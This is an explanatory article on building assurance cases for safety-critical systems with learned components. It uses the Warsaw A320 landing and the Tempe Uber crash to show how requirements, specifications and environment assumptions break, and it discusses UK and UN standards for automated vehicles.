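# Building assurance cases for AI-based systems when requirements are vague and the environment is uncertain

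## What an assurance case needs from requirements

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system meets a top-level claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety, for instance that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe on its route. Developers write such cases for systems whose failure could kill people or do other serious damage, and regulators or independent reviewers read them before the systems go into service. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands.

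Older assurance practice had no explicit argument. Engineers investigated accidents, wrote the lessons into rules, and treated a record of compliance as assurance. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that this works well for building codes but less well for systems that differ from everything before them. Newer standards set objectives and give developers more freedom in how to meet them, but mostly don't explain why meeting those objectives makes a system acceptable. An assurance case writes down those reasons so that reviewers can challenge them.

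Many systems that need an assurance case now contain a learned component, which gets its behaviour from training on data and not from written rules. Examples are software that finds lane markings in a camera image or marks a suspected tumour on a scan. Engineers often cannot write down exactly what counts as correct for such a component, and they cannot list every condition it will meet. Both problems are older than machine learning, and they are easier to see in conventional software, where the other steps from intent to test work well.

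### Claim, argument and evidence

The usual definition of an assurance case is in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports it as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports the contention that its top-level claim holds, and that includes systematic argumentation, the underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. The argument consists of reasoning steps. Each step connects sub-claims to a higher claim, which holds if the sub-claims and the step's assumptions hold.

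Suppose a warehouse runs a driverless forklift. The system-level claim, meaning the statement about the whole system in its setting that the case must justify, is that the forklift does not hit workers. One reasoning step splits this into two claims, that an infrared camera reports every worker within 10 metres and that the forklift stops within 6 metres of a report (both figures are invented). Recorded trials with workers are the evidence for the first, and brake tests under full load are the evidence for the second. The step also depends on an assumption that Adler and Klaes discuss, that the worker is warm enough on the outside for the camera to detect. Someone who walks out of the cold store in a thick insulated jacket violates this assumption. The system-level claim is then false, even though the trial records and brake tests are still valid. The warehouse can repair the case by restricting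 what workers wear, which narrows the use that the case covers.

Reasoning steps of this kind strongly support a claim without proving it. In Rushby's aviation example, engineers argue that a part is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, and conclude that it is safe. The conclusion follows only if the aircraft has no other mode. In a case about software, most sub-claims are requirements, so much of the argument consists of reasons why meeting a set of lower-level requirements ensures that a higher-level one is met.

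### Requirement, specification and environment

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering, worked out in the 1990s what such a reason has to contain. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. An environment assertion E, also called domain knowledge, is a condition in the world that holds whatever the machine does. A specification S is a condition at the boundary, on the signals that machine and world share. The developer's task is to find an S for which

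E, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything else that an engineer silently relies on belongs in E. Zave, looking back on the 1997 paper that she and Jackson wrote together, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, remarks that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button. The software can only switch a motor and read sensors, so its specification relies on two facts about the lift to meet that requirement. The sensor at a floor is on while a rising car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels 8 more inches after the motor stops. The specification therefore only has to require the software to run the motor upwards until the sensor turns on, then switch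 the motor off. The car stops 8.25 − 8 = 0.25 inches below the floor. If the brake wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor, high enough to trip a passenger, even though the software still meets its specification.

A satisfaction argument is the set of reasons why S, given E, secures R. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde divides the statements in E into three kinds because they deserve different degrees of trust. Some follow from natural law, some are hypotheses that usually hold, and some are expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator.

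### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. To slow down on the ground, the aircraft had spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Opening spoilers or reversers in flight can be catastrophic, so the designers required that they work only on the ground. No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers let the spoilers extend if each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both gears turned faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended only on the shock-absorber condition. The pilots could not override either rule.

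For the reversers the reasoning comes to this:

- Requirement: the reversers can open if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- Specification: the reversers can open if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- Assumption: both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.

The crew expected a crosswind, so they banked right against it and came in fast, but the wind had shifted and was blowing from behind. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, which left 1,275 metres to stop in. The assumption that compressed shock absorbers mean the aircraft is on the ground held throughout, and nothing opened in the air. But the requirements also relied on the converse, that an aircraft on the ground compresses both shock absorbers, and this was false for those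 nine seconds, in which the aircraft travelled 755 metres.

The wheel signal should have provided another way to release the spoilers. It relied on a different assumption, spelled out by van Lamsweerde, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. But a tyre can slide on a film of water without spinning up. The wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel speed, took hold about four seconds after the left gear made contact. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

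Investigators attributed the Warsaw accident to the crew's decisions, above all the decision to continue a fast landing with a tailwind well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and named the braking logic as a design feature that made matters worse. Although the requirements were only part of the problem, the accident clearly shows how software can do what its specification calls for while failing to meet the intent behind it. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly explain that the top requirement was valid and the software met the detailed requirements, but the two levels were not equivalent in every real condition. They consider it impossible to prevent this by putting all the needed detail into the top requirement from the start, since much of that detail depends on later design decisions.

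The designers might not have found the weak assumption through analysis alone. Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, lists the conditions that had to coincide (shifting wind, standing water, a long landing and an earth wall) and notes that the combination may not have seemed credible. Van Lamsweerde is more hopeful that a method can help. He recommends that engineers negate each critical assumption and search for circumstances that would make the negation true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. Negating that assumption quickly leads engineers to the air conditioner, which also raises engine speed and does so often on a hot day. The technique depends on someone knowing this about air conditioners, and it does not guarantee that the search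 is complete.

### Flow-down in airborne software

In civil aviation, developers of airborne software use the guidance in DO-178C to show that their software is fit for certification. (Machine learning in aircraft has separate guidance.) DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements from which a programmer can write code directly, and then into code. This stepwise refinement is called the flow-down. At each step, developers record trace links, which connect a requirement to the one it came from and to the tests that check it.

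An invented example shows the levels. Assume that airspeed arrives as a whole number of knots between 0 and 1,023.

| Level | Content | Why it secures the level above |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | In flight, the autopilot shall not use airspeed from a failed sensor for longer than 100 ms. | Hazard analysis of the aircraft |
| High-level requirement | The software shall reject every reading below 40 or above 400 knots within 100 ms of its arrival. | Assumes that a failed sensor gives readings outside 40 to 400 knots, and that the autopilot drops a rejected reading at once |
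| Low-level requirement | Every 20 ms, the check shall mark the latest reading v invalid if v < 40 or v > 400. | A reading waits at most 20 ms for the next run, and a run ends within 20 ms: 40 ms at worst |
| Code | One decision with two comparisons | Review of the code against the low-level requirement |

Testers derive their cases from the requirements, and the readings 39, 40, 400 and 401 knots are enough to test the range check. The software must reject the outer two and accept the inner two. Reading the code shows that it has the form "reject if v < a or v > b". Since it accepts 40 and 400, a is at most 40 and b is at least 400. Since it rejects 39 and 401, a must be exactly 40 and b exactly 400. Passing these four tests therefore establishes the behaviour for all 1,024 possible readings. If a programmer had typed "v <= 40" by mistake, the software would fail the test at 40. Timing needs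 separate evidence, from measurements and from an analysis of how the processor schedules its work.

The tests are strong evidence because the tester knows the program's branches. If the tester could not see inside the program, the same four passes would leave 1,020 readings unverified, because the program might treat 217 knots as a special case. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot establish that a system fails less than once in a billion demands, and that engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. DO-178C follows the same logic. According to *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, its predecessor DO-178B set no reliability number for software alone; the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour applied to the electronic flight control system as a whole.

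Structural coverage checks that the understanding is accurate. Developers run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code ran. For less critical software, every statement must run at least once. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The four readings do this because only the lower comparison is true at 39, only the upper one is true at 401, and neither is true at 40. If a programmer had left in a third branch, such as one that accepts every reading during maintenance, the record would show that no test reached it. Someone would then have to find the missing requirement or delete the branch.

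Coverage cannot reveal a branch that nobody wrote. Suppose the sensor freezes at 210 knots. The reading is in range, so the software accepts it and the autopilot flies on a dead sensor, even though all tests pass with full coverage. The error is the assumption in the table's second row about how sensors fail. Rushby noted in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that software implements. Those requirements are outside the scope of DO-178C. Bloomfield and Rushby list system failures, in which components often work to their requirements but interact in a way nobody expected. Their list includes the Boeing 737 accidents involving the automatic trim function MCAS and the loss of Air France 447, which began when ice blocked the airspeed probes.

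A trace link would not have revealed the frozen sensor either, since it records only that one requirement came from another. Rushby reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C's review of high-level requirements. The argument's two main claims are that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the high-level requirements, and that the high-level requirements contain nothing the system requirements do not call for. He reads some of the review's five other objectives, such as making each requirement verifiable, as ways to raise confidence in this comparison. The argument is sound for showing that the system requirements were copied faithfully, but it takes those requirements as given.

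### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues compared the main software safety standards and found that they share the same few principles but describe them in different terms. They call these principles "4+1" because the last one governs how thoroughly developers must establish the other four.

1. Developers define software safety requirements that address what the software can contribute to system hazards. In some drug infusion pumps the software could take one keystroke for several, so that 10 mL per hour became 100; a general demand for "correct" software does not point anyone to that failure.
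2. They maintain the intent of these requirements through every stage of decomposition. Warsaw is the example.
3. They satisfy the requirements, and have evidence for it. The Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its descent engines too early, and its testers had not adequately stressed the software with brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.
4. They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that its own design introduces. On a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005, the software had correctly ignored a failed accelerometer for years, but a restart erased the record of the failure. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken unit.

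The "+1" is that confidence in all four must be proportionate to the software's contribution to system risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two fail independently, the computerised system needs less evidence than it would without the backup.

*Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013), a companion paper, structures a safety argument around the principles. A reviewer can use them in the same way, and should know which parts of the argument compliance with a standard leaves poorly supported. By the paper's comparison, the standards cover the third principle well. They all call for traceability but are weaker on the rationale behind the links, which the second principle depends on, and they discuss hazard analysis of the software itself least of all. A developer can therefore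 have a complete set of test records but very little written reason to think that the tested requirements were the right ones.

### Four defects in a requirement

When a satisfaction argument fails, the cause is often one of four defects, which need different repairs. Jackson explains that the first three are so common in statements about the physical world because people use one word in several senses, they meet cases where they cannot decide whether a word applies, and almost every general statement has endless exceptions.

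A **vague** requirement has no sharp boundary. An example is "The software shall reject implausible changes in airspeed." Seconds before the Warsaw landing, the flight recorder logged a rise from 152.0 to 164.5 knots within one second, then a fall to 157.0 in the next. In gusty air, those readings may well have been correct. Engineers would disagree about whether the change was implausible, and the definition of the word doesn't resolve the disagreement, so somebody has to choose a limit and defend it.

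An **ambiguous** requirement has several readings, each of which may be precise. One example is "reject any speed above 400 knots". An aircraft cruising towards Warsaw with a strong tailwind had an airspeed of 268 knots and a ground speed of 551. The software would accept its speed if "speed" means airspeed, but reject it if "speed" means ground speed. Defining the term easily fixes the ambiguity, but noticing it is hard because the author and the programmer may each see only one meaning.

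An **incomplete** requirement leaves cases out. The range check above is precise and has only one reading, but it doesn't cover a sensor that freezes at 210 knots or stops sending data. Reviewers find such gaps by asking how the sensor can fail, not by rereading the requirement. Vague, ambiguous and incomplete wording all leave a difference between what the designers intend and what the specification contains. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap.

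The remaining defect is **dependence on an uncertain environment**, where the wording is clear but the conditions are unknown. "Both wheels turn faster than 72 knots" is unambiguous, but whether a landing aircraft fulfils it depends on the depth of the water, the wear of the tyres and the speed at touchdown. At Warsaw, the water lay in an uneven layer whose thickness investigators found difficult to define, and three of the four main tyres were well worn. Engineers can measure such conditions, restrict operation to a stated set of them (the operational design domain), or add a sensor that does not depend on them. They cannot solve the problem by rewording the requirement. Changing 72 knots to 50 would make it no clearer, and the spoilers would still not deploy until a wheel gripped the runway.

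## Where the chain from intent to test breaks in learned components

An engineer could read the rules in the Warsaw braking logic and compare them with the intent, but a learned component has no such rules. Engineers train a pedestrian detector on labelled images, and nobody writes the low-level requirements that would connect "do not hit pedestrians" to the detector's output. The reviewer has a system-level claim and test results, and has to find out which links between them are missing.

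### Three causes of the semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the semantic gap to three root causes. The first is an open operating domain. City streets contain road users of many sizes and speeds, new kinds of vehicle appear, and people change their behaviour once automated cars are around, so even a complete description would go out of date. The second is the complexity of the system, which combines several kinds of sensor because each has its own weaknesses, and interprets their signals with algorithms whose decisions are hard to decipher. The third is the transfer to the system of judgements that nobody had to specify while a person was driving. For example, a driver who meets an obstacle may cross a solid line to get round it. This breaks a traffic rule, but other drivers expect it, and someone may run into the back of a car that stops instead.

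The medical example is AI Clinician, an advisory system for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The intent is to cure the patient, but the specification is much narrower. The software uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states. It then picks one of five dose levels for each treatment, giving 25 possible combinations, to make the patient likely to move to a better-scoring state. It doesn't take into account how the patient reached the present state, and it has only the information in the electronic record. A doctor at the bedside might see that a patient already has too much fluid while the software still recommends more. The intent isn't settled either, since doctors disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

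Testing does not easily expose this gap. Following the software's recommendations and comparing the outcomes with those of ordinary care would be a direct test, but it could harm patients. The developers instead used past records to estimate the value of the software's advice and compared it with the value of the clinical teams' decisions. To make the comparison possible, they modelled the doctors as if they, too, decided only from the patient's present state. The evidence relies on the same simplification as the specification, so a good result is weak evidence about patients whose history matters.

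Burton and colleagues observe that developers in both domains currently narrow the gap by restricting the function, for instance to closely mapped parts of a city. This gives up some of the benefit the system was supposed to bring.

### Learning moves the specification problem

When nobody can write rules for recognising a pedestrian, engineers can train a model on examples instead. Burton and colleagues argue that this only transfers the problem. Developers no longer have to derive a suitable specification, but they now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent without a specification that defines what to check.

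Four tests were enough for the airspeed check, which had written limits and readable code. For a trained detector, the tester has an image, a label that a person gave it, and the detector's output. If the output matches the label, the detector was right about that image, but the tester still knows little about the next one. Burton and colleagues describe a detector that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. With a threshold of 50%, the first frame passes the test and the second fails.

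Whether such a flip is dangerous depends on the software that receives the output. In a tracker that averages over ten frames, it would have little effect, since nine frames at 83% and one at 26% average 77%. A tracker that treats every new label as a new object would lose all record of how the pedestrian was moving. Engineers therefore cannot specify how steady the detector has to be until they examine the component that uses its output. This dependence had fatal consequences in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car killed a pedestrian.

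### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. An automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. It normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal of continuing along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict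 a crossing from her measured speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quoted a blunter sentence from an earlier report on the investigation, that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is more exact and more useful to a reviewer, because it gives the condition under which the software could have predicted the crossing. That condition never held:

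| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
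| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |

The woman was walking across the lanes, and the sensors detected her throughout. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using the earlier positions that would have shown her sideways movement, so it wrongly treated her as either standing still or moving along a lane.

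At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and, going by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the woman. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22), or about 8.5 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Because its engineers worried about false alarms, they had also designed the software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, and then to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software began a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

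Written as a satisfaction argument, the design assumed roughly that people either cross the road near a crosswalk or are classified as pedestrians for long enough for the software to measure their speed. Neither condition held that evening. Adding a crossing goal for pedestrians would not have repaired the argument by itself, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions would have given the software a track that moved across the road, whatever label it assigned her. The chain therefore broke where "predict where people will walk" was turned into a rule that needed steadier labels than the perception software could provide.

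Uber later changed the rules on goals, earlier positions and emergency braking. When it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but the new version also classified objects better, so a reviewer cannot tell from this simulation how much each change contributed.

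The designers had the relevant knowledge. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their training prepared them for this, but the knowledge did not lead to a requirement on path prediction. Tempe is therefore a clearer failure of requirements work than Warsaw, where the danger may have been harder to foresee.

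The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause, and found that her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. So the safety of the test programme depended on a second assumption, that the operator would be attentive. Her phone was streaming a video for the entire trip, and she was looking down for nearly a third of that time. A camera in the car recorded this, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings.

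### Specification and performance insufficiencies

The Tempe crash involved two kinds of weakness that need different repairs. The first, a specification insufficiency, is a gap in what the designers asked for. The design assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, so even software that implemented it perfectly would not have predicted that a person would cross there. The second, a performance insufficiency, is a component's failure to do what the designers asked. The perception software was supposed to classify pedestrians correctly and failed to do so. Better training data might have improved the classification, but it would not have added the missing goal.

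*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains how the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 treats such weaknesses. The standard covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, and it calls a circumstance that reveals a weakness a triggering condition. At Tempe, this was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Developers are supposed to search for triggering conditions, then change the design or restrict where the system operates.

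Reviewers can decide which kind of insufficiency they have found by asking whether the hazard would remain if the component met all its requirements. This is harder to answer when training data take the place of written requirements. Suppose a dataset contains no people pushing bicycles, and the detector misses them. If the requirement was "detect all pedestrians", the detector has performed badly. If only the dataset defines what counts as a pedestrian, the designers never specified that the detector should detect these people. A developer who attributes the misses to the model may retrain it on more data with the same omission.

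### Gaps under the 4+1 principles

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the gaps that developers must close before AI-based autonomous systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse why assurance arguments for these systems are uncertain and identify extensions to conventional methods that might reduce the gaps. A reviewer can locate such gaps more easily by taking the 4+1 principles of software safety in turn, because each concerns a different part of the argument.

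Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for learned components or links them to system-level requirements. One difficulty is that the same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on the situation. Missing a speed-limit sign is riskier on a busy highway than on an empty one, so a single accuracy figure for sign recognition does not determine the risk of harm.

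The second principle, keeping the intent intact through decomposition, is weakest at the handover between two frameworks. Developers can use SACE, an eight-stage process for a whole autonomous system, to derive safety requirements for each component. They can then use AMLAS, a six-stage process for learned components, to turn these into requirements on the model and its data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that neither framework gives detailed guidance on how to write the model's requirements, assess them, or demonstrate that they trace back to the system. Hawkins is the lead author of both frameworks, which gives this criticism some weight.

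The third principle concerns evidence that the requirements are met, which usually comes from comparing outputs with labels. Those labels can change when the same person labels the same item again. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Street scenes may be easier or harder to label than web pages, but a developer who reports 99% agreement with the labels should also report how consistent each labeller is when labelling the same items again.

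The fourth principle concerns finding hazardous behaviour. Traditional methods start from the failure of a part and trace its effects through the system. Burton and McDermid consider these methods insufficient for hazards that come from interactions, such as the interaction at Tempe between shifting labels and a rule about earlier positions. ISO 21448 calls for an argument that few unknown triggering conditions remain, but it gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "few".

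The "+1" concerns confidence in the other four. Burton and McDermid define assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. There can be doubt about the evidence, the reasoning, the top-level claim, and whether the case still holds after the environment has changed. Burton and colleagues add that for autonomous systems, it is hard even to know how much confidence to require.

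### What practitioners report

Engineers who build perception systems describe many of the same gaps. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in the Swedish car industry, in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. Breaking down requirements came up in every session, and 90% of the participants discussed it. Participants could often follow conventional practice part of the way. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of a functional architecture. Another could roughly derive the accuracy a function needed from its requirements, but could not say how precise the annotations had to be, because that depends on how the software works. The developers have to make that translation, and with several translations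 in a row "it is easy for things to get lost".

Seven of the 19 interviewees raised traceability. When a vehicle misses a performance target, they find it hard to tell which module is responsible, because each may work as intended while the combination behaves strangely. Two interviewees also had clients whose accuracy requirements were clear and precise but unachievable, in one case because of the data the client had supplied. A reviewer should therefore not assume that someone derived a number just because it is precise.

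*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same 19 people's answers about data and annotation, so its results are not independent confirmation. It reports that companies lack common metrics for how varied a dataset is, select data in ways others cannot inspect, and often have no specification for annotators to follow. At a workshop with 25 people from industry, data selection received more votes than any other topic about specifying data, but that was only six of the 46 votes cast (13%), which is too few to support a ranking.

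A later interview study suggests that documents also fall behind the models they describe. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. (They report 13 companies, but only 11 appear in their list of interviewees.) They conclude that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they update and verify requirements, until the written requirements no longer match the learned behaviour. Their quotations only partly support this. The first one they give for this mismatch is about the need to track objects and predict their movement, and doesn't mention outdated documents. A software engineer's remark is more relevant, saying that risk analysis gives different scores as tools and methods change, so the testing has to change too.

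Both groups of researchers worked mainly with the Swedish car industry, and neither counted accidents or failed tests. Their interviews are good evidence that engineers struggle to build these links, but they don't show how often a missing link has made a vehicle unsafe.

### Human drivers have no specification either

Authorities license human drivers without defining "pedestrian" or listing the situations a driver must master. A candidate passes a short test and is then allowed to drive in snow, at night or in an unfamiliar city. It can seem unfair to demand a chain of requirements from software that has already driven much further than any learner.

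The comparison leaves out how much an examiner can take for granted. After years among people and vehicles, a candidate knows that someone pushing a bicycle is a person, that this is the same person from one second to the next, and that people sometimes cross where they shouldn't. The examiner checks her control of the car and her grasp of the rules, and relies on this background for everything else. The Tempe software failed on all three points. Burton and McDermid include this missing background among the causes of the semantic gap, because a system that takes over a decision from a person lacks that person's understanding of its context. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that human drivers are very good at handling edge cases and that neural networks will not be. The rest of Uber's fleet of 2017 Volvos also had the same weakness because they ran the same system, whereas two human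 drivers seldom have identical blind spots.

This reply explains why a short test is not enough for software, but it does not prove that a written specification is the only alternative. A very long record of safe driving could in principle support the same claim, within statistical limits. Machines' lack of understanding may also shrink as systems improve, though a developer who claims that it has should provide evidence for the particular system. The assumptions behind a human licence can fail as well. The Tempe operator had a valid licence, considerable experience and training on the system. Her licence was evidence that she could drive, but Uber relied on her to watch a machine drive, and the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at that.

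### Signs of a broken link

A reviewer can discover many of these breaks in the documents before looking at a single test result.

- Trace links have no reasons attached. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call for an explanation of why the lower-level requirements are adequate and sufficient, in addition to the link. The reviewer can pick a few links and ask what would have to be true on the road for the lower requirement to hold and the higher one to fail. If the engineers have never considered this, they have no satisfaction argument for that step.
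- A metric has no hazard behind it. Suppose a test set follows 100 pedestrians through 100 frames each, and the detector finds them in 99% of the 10,000 cases. The 100 misses could be one frame for each pedestrian, which a tracker can bridge. They could also be every frame of one pedestrian, whom the car would never detect. A target of 99% does not distinguish between the two.
- Nobody has followed a component's errors into the next component. For a detector, the reviewer should ask what happens to the predicted path when the label changes and then changes back.
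- Operators' reports, training manuals or incident logs describe events that appear in no requirement.
- The requirements are older than the model. If a team has retrained the model three times since anyone last edited its acceptance criteria, someone should confirm that the criteria still fit what it does.
- The argument relies on a person to step in, and the only evidence is that person's training record. Recordings of what operators actually do are better evidence, provided that someone watches them.

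## Turning a vague safety intent into a claim that can be judged

A reviewer can't judge whether evidence supports a claim until the claim has a settled meaning, and "This car drives safely" doesn't have one. The developer of a road vehicle often can't replace it with something easier to test, because the wording comes from the law. Whoever writes the case has to keep the legal phrase at the top, choose an interpretation, and argue that a vehicle that meets the interpretation also meets the phrase. This is called a satisfaction argument, and it can fail, as the one at Warsaw did.

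### Careful and competent drivers in the law

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act defines safe travel as travel to "an acceptably safe standard", which is circular, and leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles that the transport secretary must write. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), those principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them.

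The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same words, requiring "as a general concept" that the system be no less safe than a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to do much of the work of interpreting the phrase.

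As of October 2026, neither text is binding. The department published its draft statement in June, and the consultation ran until 9 September. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* notes that officials still have to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the result. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects it to reach Parliament in 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules on 24 June. One of them, provisionally No. 185, governs vehicle approvals. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting countries six months to object to this regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it enters into force around the end of January 2027, later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road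 for driverless vehicles* (2026) suggested when it expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

British courts already use a similar phrase for human drivers. A driver is guilty of dangerous driving if the driving falls far below what is expected of a competent and careful driver and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The phrase works without a definition because a jury applies it to one event, afterwards, knowing what happened. An assurance case has to apply it in advance to every journey the vehicle will make.

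### Which driver is the yardstick

Whether an automated fleet is judged safe enough can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover 20 million of those miles and have 60 of the crashes, so the remaining, careful drivers have 40 crashes in 80 million miles, or 50 per 100 million. A fleet with 70 crashes per 100 million miles has a crash rate 30% lower than the average driver's and 40% higher than the careful driver's. If it replaced average driving mile for mile, it would make the roads safer but miss the careful-driver standard. A fleet with 50 crashes per 100 million miles would meet that standard, but if cheap rides doubled the distance people travelled, there would still be 100 crashes. The assurance case has to address both of the Act's outcomes, because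 achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The commissions' joint report also discusses whether the standard can be measured and how fairly it distributes risk.

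The Department for Transport's draft lists ten principles about behaviour that examiners can test before deployment, for example that the vehicle should predict hazards and adapt its driving to the weather. The department decided against a numerical target such as "x% fewer collisions than human drivers". It argues that early deployments will be too small for statistically significant results, that risk varies between types of road, and that some police forces' collision data are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to let the vehicle onto the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping, but defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

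The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This assumes that serious failures the tests don't reveal are rare. A human candidate's everyday experience supports that assumption, but a learned component has no such experience, and the department expects automated vehicles to introduce different risks. A developer can use the ten principles as sub-claims, but needs a separate argument that they cover every important source of crashes.

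Some of the principles also remain vague. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object to requiring a vehicle to "seek to minimise" risk because they want it to take active steps to do so. They also think "being considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists is weaker than the standard it is meant to express. techUK, an industry association, supports basing the principles on behaviours rather than numbers but asks for more guidance on how to apply them.

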